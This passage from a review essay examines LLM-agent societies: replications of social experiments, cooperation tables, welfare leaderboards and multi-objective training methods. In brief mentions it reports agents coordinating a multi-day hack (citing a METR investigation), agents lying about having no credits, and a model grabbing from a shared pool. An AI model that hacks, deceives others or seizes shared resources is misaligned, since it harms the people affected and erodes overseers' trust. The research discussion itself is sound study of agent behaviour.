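
The other changes are harder to interpret. In the second experiment, a group counts as balanced if its relationships fit a well-known theory, for example if two friends share an enemy. Hiding the theory from the agents reduced balance by 26 percentage points, while adding conversation alone made almost no difference. However, the team also replaced a direct question about each relationship with a program that judged the tone of the agents' descriptions, so the new measurement may explain some of the drop. In the majority experiment, agents may have conformed less simply because the majority's view is harder to work out from a conversation than from a count.

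The team chose these five experiments because each broke at least one principle and had published its code. Four of the five results changed substantially, but we can't infer from this what proportion of the field's results would. A study can also break several principles and still reach a result that holds up, as the friendship network experiment did.

### Human-like groups without human-like members

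Even a group of agents that matches human data may do so for different reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The agents chose between "green" and "brown" rather than "cooperate" and "defect", to make the game harder to recognise.

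The researchers tested nine open models and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human level. As with people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled. The standard deviation in the table shows how much cooperation rates varied between individuals.

| Network | People: average | People: standard deviation | Agents: average | Agents: standard deviation |
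|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% | 17.0 points | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 points | 31.4% | 14.8 points |
| Grid, neighbours change | 29.2% | 20.9 points | 23.8% | 4.7 points |
| Uneven, neighbours change | 32.2% | 20.9 points | 36.1% | 8.9 points |

The agents' averages are fairly close to the people's, though the researchers had picked the model for this similarity. In three of the four conditions, the agents varied much less than the people did. People were more likely to cooperate after their neighbours had cooperated, whereas agents on the regular grid that had just defected were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't correct how the agents reacted to their neighbours.

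Suppose three groups of ten agents each cooperate 40% of the time. We then replace one agent that sometimes or always defects with one that always cooperates.

| Rule in the group | Before | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent cooperates at random in 40% of rounds | 40% | 46% |
| Four always cooperate and six never do | 40% | 50% |
| Four always cooperate; six do so only if at least half of the other nine did last round | 40% | 100% |

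The third group changes completely because each conditional agent now sees five cooperators among the other nine instead of four. Before the replacement, the second and third groups looked identical, even agent by agent. To predict the effect of a new rule or member, a researcher therefore has to know how agents respond to one another, not just how they behave on average.

### Cooperation at any level of risk

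Agents can also cooperate without responding to the reasons for doing so. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game about avoiding a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose their remaining units with probability $p$.

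An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. Paying is therefore better for the group only if

$$20 > 40(1-p)$$

or when the risk is above 50%. At a risk of 10%, each player would keep 36 units on average by paying nothing.

Each group consisted of six copies of the same model. The table gives the average number of units each agent paid. The selfish-goal prompts stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

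| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

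With the usual prompt, every model except Grok paid almost the same whether the risk was above or below 50%. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Fear of losing everything could explain why an agent pays at 10% risk, but not why four of the five models paid when there was no risk, since paying then only cost them money and helped nobody.

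The usual prompt used moral language, named the type of game and hinted at an equal split. Removing the hint didn't lower any model's payments, and neutral wording without the name made little difference to most models' payments. Stating a selfish goal reduced most payments at zero risk. When asked directly, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified the more profitable strategy at each level of risk, but they kept paying about the same amount.

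Researchers who test only one condition can easily mistake a fixed habit for strategy. Suppose one agent calculates the best choice for its group and another always contributes 2 units a round. At 90% risk, both contribute 20 in total, and groups of either kind avoid the disaster. The first agent stops contributing only at a lower risk. Similarly, five fishermen who each take 10 tons from GovSim's full lake may have worked out the limit or may just be choosing a round number. If the fish population grew by half each month instead of doubling, the limit would fall to about 6.7 tons each, and a habit of taking 10 would deplete the stock.

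A habit can also go unnoticed when a model plays only with copies of itself, because the copies never face an unusual partner. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed each model with five scripted players. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal share. With partners that never contributed, Qwen and Grok each wasted more than 11 units after the target was out of reach.

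The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a little too strong. Four of the models barely responded to risk, but they changed their payments considerably depending on their partners. Claude and Gemini, for instance, almost always stopped paying once the outcome was certain.

### When the agents themselves are the subject

Many of these criticisms assume that researchers want to learn about people. Lee and colleagues want to study societies of AI agents in their own right, and the PIMMUR team explicitly exempts studies only of how a group of machines behaves. Group behaviour among agents also occurs outside simulations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day hack.

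In research on the agents themselves, a simulation should resemble the agents that will be deployed, rather than humans. The narrow spread that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found therefore doesn't matter. If a company deploys a thousand copies of one model, the simulation should use identical copies too. Recall of training text also becomes part of the behaviour under study, since deployed agents will have been trained on text about the tragedy of the commons.

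A model that recognises a famous experiment may behave differently in an ordinary task with the same incentives, such as sharing computing time. Researchers need to test the model in that task, or at least under several unfamiliar descriptions of the problem.

Steering also remains a problem, because a researcher who claims that agents developed restraint on their own has to show that it survives without an instruction to conserve fish. An engineer who only wants the fish conserved can give that instruction and needn't care whether the result is emergent. The same problem arises on real platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where Lee and colleagues note that public posts don't reveal how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users direct them.

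Measurement errors and fixed habits matter as much for machines as for people. Huynh and colleagues showed, without needing human data, that most of their agents paid to prevent a disaster that could not happen. Such habits can be fragile in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped paying in the last round.

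## Several objectives and no single optimiser

An engineer who wants to conserve fish usually also wants a large catch, a fair division and no starving fishermen. These goals can conflict, and she may not control the agents that have to achieve them.

### Three problems that look alike

A single agent may have several goals. A household agent, for example, may want electricity that is both cheap and clean. It can weigh price against pollution and act on the result, because it makes the whole decision itself.

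A designer may also want several things from a society. In Emergence World, no town did best on every indicator. The mixed town was more generous than the Claude town but lost most of its agents. The designer has to decide which goals matter more and then get the agents to achieve them.

The hardest case is a society in which each agent has its own goals and nobody is in charge. The outcome depends on the combined choices of all the agents and may be one that none of them wanted.

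### Pareto-optimal outcomes and weighted sums

Suppose an outcome $x$ has scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$ on $m$ objectives, where higher is better. It dominates another outcome $y$ if

$$f_k(x) \ge f_k(y) \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad f_k(x) > f_k(y) \text{ for at least one } k$$

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no possible outcome dominates it. Improving one objective then always means worsening another. There are usually many such outcomes, and their scores form the Pareto front.

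To pick one of them, a designer can use scalarisation, which turns the scores into a single number. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

$$u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k f_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Each objective can also be a different agent's payoff. In the two fishers' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual restraint (3 each) dominates mutual defection (1 each), which is the only equilibrium. The other two outcomes, in which one fisher gets 4 and the other 0, are unfair but Pareto-optimal. The equilibrium is therefore the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal.

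This is possible because an equilibrium rules out only gains that an agent could make alone. In a Pareto-optimal outcome, no joint change would help at least one agent without harming another.

### Shared rewards, separate values

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) separates what an agent receives from how much the agent values it. The reward is a list of results, such as cost and time, and the utility function turns that list into one number. Agents may share their rewards, their utility function, both or neither.

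In the survey's main example, two commuters each choose between a taxi and a train. The costs and times below come from the survey. The last column applies illustrative weights of 0.7 to cost and 0.3 to time.

| Choice | Cost | Time | Weighted burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Taxi alone | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Train | 5 | 30 | 12.5 |

If both commuters take the train, neither wants to switch alone, because taking a taxi alone raises the burden from 12.5 to 17. They are stuck in this equilibrium even though they have identical preferences and would both be better off sharing a taxi. If one of them puts a weight of 0.9 on cost, the train's burden for her falls to 7.5. She then takes the train whatever the other does, so they can't share a taxi.

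When agents share both rewards and utility, the problem is in principle the same as for a single agent that controls all their actions. It can still be very large. If five fishermen can each take any whole number of tons from 0 to 100 a month, there are about 10.5 billion possible combinations of catches each month.

When each agent has its own rewards and utility, the best joint plan for one agent may be a dominated plan for another. An outside body can still combine the agents' utilities into a measure of social welfare and try to maximise it, which is again the designer's problem. Rădulescu and colleagues call this the social choice perspective.

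### A fishery in its last month

The next example is an illustration based on GovSim's 100-ton lake. Suppose the group keeps the lake full by taking 50 tons a month for eleven months. In the last month it takes $x$ tons, somewhere between 50 and 100, and the remaining fish double as usual. Ignoring the rule that a nearly empty lake collapses, the results are

$$\text{total catch} = 550 + x, \qquad \text{next month's stock} = 200 - 2x$$

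| Last month's catch | Total catch | Next month's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 100 |
| 75 | 625 | 50 |
| 100 | 650 | 0 |

Every value of $x$ in this range is Pareto-optimal, because each extra ton caught means two tons fewer next month. With a weight of $w$ on the catch and $1-w$ on the stock, the weighted sum is

$$w(550 + x) + (1-w)(200 - 2x) = \text{constant} + (3w - 2)x$$

If $w$ is above two-thirds, the sum is highest when the group empties the lake. If $w$ is below two-thirds, it is highest when the group catches 50 tons. At exactly two-thirds, where the catch counts twice as much as the stock, every catch from 50 tons to the whole lake is equally good. So a designer who wants a half-full lake can't get one by adjusting the weights. She could instead require a stock of at least 50 tons and then maximise the catch, which gives $x = 75$.

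A weighted sum can't select some Pareto-optimal outcomes if the Pareto front curves inwards. Suppose three outcomes score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. The middle one is Pareto-optimal, but with any weights that add up to 1, its weighted sum is 4, while at least one of the extremes gets 5 or more.

GovSim's efficiency score doesn't help, because it is capped at 1 once the total catch reaches 600 tons. A group that reaches that total gets the same score whether it leaves the lake empty or full. The GPT-4o king's grab from the shared pool in the last month shows that this can happen in practice.

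The designer's weights may not affect the outcome. If the fishermen know which month is the last and each cares only about its own catch, they will take everything. The society ends up with 650 tons caught and no fish left, even if its designer would have chosen the opposite end of the front.

### Forty fish for five agents

Fairness rules are another way to choose between outcomes, but different rules can lead to very different results when resources are scarce. In a second illustration, five agents each need 10 fish to survive and there are only 40. An equal division gives each agent 8, so all five starve. If four agents get 10 each, they live and the fifth dies.

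Four common rules compare the two divisions as follows:

- The utilitarian rule picks the largest total.
- The equal-share rule picks the smallest differences between agents.
- The worst-off rule picks the division that is best for whoever gets least.
- The Nash-product rule multiplies the agents' benefits together and picks the largest product.

Each rule needs a measure of benefit. The table applies the rules with benefit measured first in fish and then in survival, where living counts as 1 and dying as 0.

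| Rule | Benefit measured in fish | Benefit measured as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Tie, 40 in total either way | Feed four (4 against 0) |
| Equal share | 8 each | 8 each, since all die alike |
| Worst-off | 8 each (8 against 0) | Tie, since somebody dies either way |
| Nash product | 8 each (32,768 against 0) | Tie, 0 either way |

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of rule. Both divisions are Pareto-optimal if outcomes are measured in fish. But if they are measured by survival, feeding four agents dominates the equal division, because four survive instead of none and the fifth dies either way. A designer who measures survival and rejects dominated outcomes must therefore reject the equal division, however much she cares about equality.

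Rădulescu and colleagues describe a weaker test of fairness, Lorenz dominance, whose result reverses in the same way. It compares running totals of the benefits, added from lowest to highest. Measured in fish, the totals are 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 for the equal division and 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 for the unequal one, so the equal division is at least as good at every step. Measured in survival, the totals are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the equal division and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 for the unequal one, so the unequal division dominates.

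The agents could also draw lots to decide who goes without. One agent still starves, but before the draw each has an 80% chance of living. If we apply the rules to these chances, the lottery is perfectly equal, the worst-off agent has 0.8 instead of 0, and the product is about 0.33 instead of 0.

Rădulescu and colleagues make the same distinction for agents in general. An agent can apply its utility function to its average result over many runs, or apply it to each run's result and then average the utilities. A fisherman who needs 7 fish, and gets 14 in half of all runs and none in the rest, has enough on average but goes hungry in half the runs. The choice can also affect whether an equilibrium exists. If agents apply utility to average results and their utility isn't a weighted sum, even a simple game may have no equilibrium.

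### Language models as allocators

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines which trade-offs models make when they are in charge. Each of 20 models acts as the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to twelve workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks come from mathematics and factual research and are arranged in 63 sequences of 50. If a worker fails, the mayor can give the task to another.

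A worker earns a commission for each task it is assigned, even if it fails, so the number of tasks it receives counts as its welfare. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of those numbers. Efficiency is the return on investment, which is correct answers divided by computing cost. The overall score is fairness times efficiency. The mayor is told in its prompt to be fair and efficient, and it sees both measures after each assignment.

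Shi and colleagues also tested simple rules with no language model as mayor. The table gives three of them and four of the models.

| Mayor | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: workers with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
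| Rule: a random worker | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored highest of the models, but two of the simple rules beat it. Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. GPT-5-High came last, although it ranked second on Arena, a leaderboard for general chat.

The score itself combines fairness and efficiency into one number, and a different formula could change the order. The top five models are fairly secure as a group, because they are the only models that no other model beats on both fairness and efficiency. Their order is less secure, because the published scores differ from the product of average fairness and average efficiency, and ranking by that product would put Claude Sonnet 4 first.

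Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a utilitarian tendency to put efficiency before equality. Their figures support only part of this. The models did concentrate work on a few workers, but the rule that allocated work by past returns was far more efficient than any of them. GPT-5-High had the lowest fairness of all 20 models, yet its efficiency was the second-lowest.

A better explanation may be that some models relied too heavily on the workers' standard benchmark scores, which the mayor receives at the start. Grok 4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with these scores but only 0.26 with the returns the workers produced. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76.

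The trade-off also moved with the prompt. Shi and colleagues tried four additions on ten of the models:

| Addition to the prompt | Average change in fairness | Average change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| A penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Evidence and appeals to social norms | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| Fairness presented as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 |

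The threat of a penalty raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and lowered its efficiency by about 18. When the mayor could write only one sentence of reasoning, eight of nine models distributed work less equally, but only five became more efficient.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may allocate differently. The experiment also tests only part of the designer's problem, because the mayor could impose any compromise it chose. The workers' answers were computed in advance, so no worker could refuse a task, bargain for more or hide its ability.

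### Training one model on several objectives

Researchers have made more progress when all the objectives belong to a single model or agent. Their methods are mostly designed to avoid fixing the weight of each objective too early.

One approach is to keep several candidates. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve an agent's written plan of action without retraining the agent's model. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt for task performance, quality of conduct and safety. For each objective, another model rewrites the best plan so far to fix the weaknesses the evaluator found. Two rounds produce seven attempts, including the original. The program keeps every attempt that no other dominates and applies the user's priorities only at the end. On a travel-planning benchmark, this improved scores on all three objectives for all three models tested.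 In the fishery, this method would keep the 75-ton catch as a candidate, whereas a weighted sum would probably discard it.

Pareto ranking uses dominance during training itself. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train agents to answer correctly with few calls to outside tools. The program samples several attempts at a question and sorts them into ranks. Rank 1 contains the attempts that no other dominates, rank 2 those that only rank-1 attempts dominate, and so on. An attempt in rank $\rho$ then receives the training signal

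$$A = N - \rho + 1 + \beta(\hat{r} - 0.5)$$

where $N$ is the number of ranks, $\hat{r}$ is the attempt's weighted score compared with others in its rank, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is at most 1. The last term can shift the signal by at most half a point either way, so an attempt never overtakes one in a better rank. The user's weights still matter, but only within a rank.

Other methods work on each objective's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would improve that objective. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for a direction that improves all the objectives at once and rescale the gradients so that a neglected objective isn't held back. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to be helpful and harmless. On one dataset, training only for helpfulness gave scores of 9.5 for helpfulness and −11.8 for harmlessness.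 Training only for harmlessness gave −7.2 and 13.1, and their method gave 7.5 and 7.9.

Finding such a direction takes a lot of computation for large models. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) replaces the calculation with an approximation. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, the paper estimates that this takes about ten operations instead of a trillion. Both gradient methods stop at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves every objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that such a point may not be Pareto-optimal, since a larger change might still improve them all.

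Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, try to escape these points by treating each preference as a player in a negotiation. If a change harms one preference but benefits the others enough, the program temporarily gives the harmed preference's objection less weight. This is meant to let the model get through a temporary loss and end up better on every preference. With Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model rated the result 5.7 for helpfulness and 9.3 for harmlessness, compared with 5.2 and 8.9 for Li, Zhang and colleagues' method.

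### What goes wrong in a society

Tan and colleagues' negotiation shows how much these methods depend on having one controller. Unlike a preference inside a model, a fisherman can leave the negotiation, lie about his losses or starve while he waits for the promised improvement. He may refuse to catch less for a month even if the lake would later hold more fish, and if he has no savings, that may be the right choice.

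The methods also need fairly stable conditions. He and Maghsudi's proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that small changes to the model change its gradients only slightly. Their reward models, which score the answers, also stay the same during training. In a society, each agent's best action changes as the others learn. At GovSim's lake, for example, an agent benefits from restraint only while the others show it too. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test environments for agents with several objectives, identifies these shifts in the best action as one of the difficulties that single-agent settings don't have.

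Finally, optimising for several objectives requires someone to know them. A trainer who wants a helpful and harmless model has a score for each goal, but agents that work for different users may have private goals that the designer may not know. Felten and colleagues describe individual rewards with unknown utility functions as an important open challenge. One possible solution is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's results are Pareto-optimal for that agent given what the others do. But few methods can find a full set of these equilibria, and the one Felten and colleagues cite works only for games with special structure, such as symmetry.

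Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, say that optimisation with individual utility functions "remains unsolved". They argue that agents need to see or model one another's preferences to reach an equilibrium. Their method trains the agents together, with everyone's preferences visible, then lets each act alone. It assumes that an agent's preferences follow from what it observes, as when a traveller in a hurry cares more about punctuality than price.

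The argument may be too strong, because the standard theory of games with private information allows for players who know only the probabilities of one another's preferences. In practice, though, an agent's messages are poor evidence of what it needs, because an agent that says it has no credits may be lying, as some were in Emergence World.

A designer who controls every agent's preferences has another option. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives agent $i$ the payoff

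$$U_i = J_{\text{team}} + p_i^\top \mathbf{J}_i$$

where $J_{\text{team}}$ is the team's objective, $\mathbf{J}_i$ is a list of the agent's own objectives and $p_i$ contains their weights. An equilibrium for fixed weights may be bad for the team, so the method searches for weights whose equilibrium is good for it. A company that writes all the prompts could try something similar. It couldn't do so in a market where every agent belongs to a different customer.

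### Who sets the weights

The designer must first choose a function $W$ that takes the utilities of all $n$ agents, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and ranks the possible outcomes. Simulation cannot determine $W$, because the data show what each outcome contains but not how much an agent's death should count against a larger catch. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, whoever wrote the prompt had a good deal of influence over the answer.

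Rădulescu and colleagues recommend computing a coverage set, which contains at least one best plan for every utility function the user might have, and then letting people choose from it. This works when all agents receive the same rewards. They describe extending it to individual rewards as an open question.

Another option is to ask the agents for their weights and average them, which Rădulescu and colleagues suggest as a starting compromise. The last month of the fishery shows why the agents may not keep to an average. Suppose each agent values a ton of next month's stock at $p$ times a ton of its own catch. Once the group has taken 50 tons, an agent that takes another ton gains 1 but reduces next month's stock by 2 tons, which it values at $2p$, so it holds back only if $p$ is above 0.5. Four of the agents have $p = 0.6$ and one has $p = 0.4$. Their average is 0.56, so a planner who used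 the average would keep the lake full. But the agent with $p = 0.4$ gains from every extra ton, so it takes all that remains. If the others foresee this, they have no reason to hold back either.

Asking agents for their preferences also gives them a reason to lie. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, uses payments to make honesty each agent's best choice. It has worked for some problems with several objectives, including ones where each agent has a main goal and minimum requirements, similar to a need for food, for the others. But Rădulescu and colleagues point out that these mechanisms typically need near-optimal plans and agents that can state their preferences exactly. Language-model agents may not have exact preferences. In Rehm's votes on removal, adding one sentence about duty changed most of the agents' answers.

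### Who gets the credit

To improve a society, a designer has to know which agents helped or harmed each objective. The same agent may deserve credit for increasing the catch and blame for depleting the fish stock. The designer therefore needs a number $c_{ik}$ for agent $i$'s contribution to each objective $k$, chosen so that agents rewarded for these contributions improve the society.

A common solution is the difference reward, which compares the group's result with what it would have been without the agent. Rădulescu and colleagues describe experiments in which it led to faster learning and better outcomes than rewarding agents for their local results or for the group's result. Applied to next month's stock in GovSim's full lake, it gives the following:

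| Each of five agents tries to take | Next month's stock | Stock if one agent had taken nothing | Loss blamed on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 tons | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 tons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each of the five agents tries to catch 20 tons, the method attributes a combined loss of 200 tons to them, although the lake held only 100. When each tries to catch 30 tons, the method attributes no loss to anyone, because any four of them would have emptied the lake without the fifth, so the worst overfishing gets the same score as perfect restraint.

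The calculation also assumes that the others would have acted the same way without the agent. That is doubtful when agents talk, since removing one fisherman also removes its proposals and complaints. A designer could rerun the simulation without that agent, but would need many runs for each one.

### What keeps a compromise in place

Suppose the designer chooses a catch of 75 tons for the last month, or 15 per agent. A selfish agent can take an extra ton without losing anything it cares about. The designer therefore needs rules that make the chosen outcome an equilibrium, preferably without having to know every agent's weights. Agents can negotiate an unstable outcome that is better for everyone, but only if the deal is binding. The lottery for 40 fish also needs a binding agreement, since the loser has an incentive to break it after the draw.

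Groups of agents can defect together too. Rădulescu and colleagues discuss a game in which agents form coalitions, and every member of a coalition receives the same list of results. A division into coalitions is stable if no group of agents would all prefer to leave and form their own. With a single objective, a stable division always exists, because the members of a coalition value its results equally. With two objectives, a stable division may not exist, even if all the agents use weighted sums with almost identical weights. Agents could then keep switching partners and never sign a contract.

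Binding contracts worked best in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but each player there had only one payoff. With several objectives, a contract must also weight them against each other, for example by stating how many tons of fish left in the lake are worth one ton caught. The agents would have to agree on these weights before signing.
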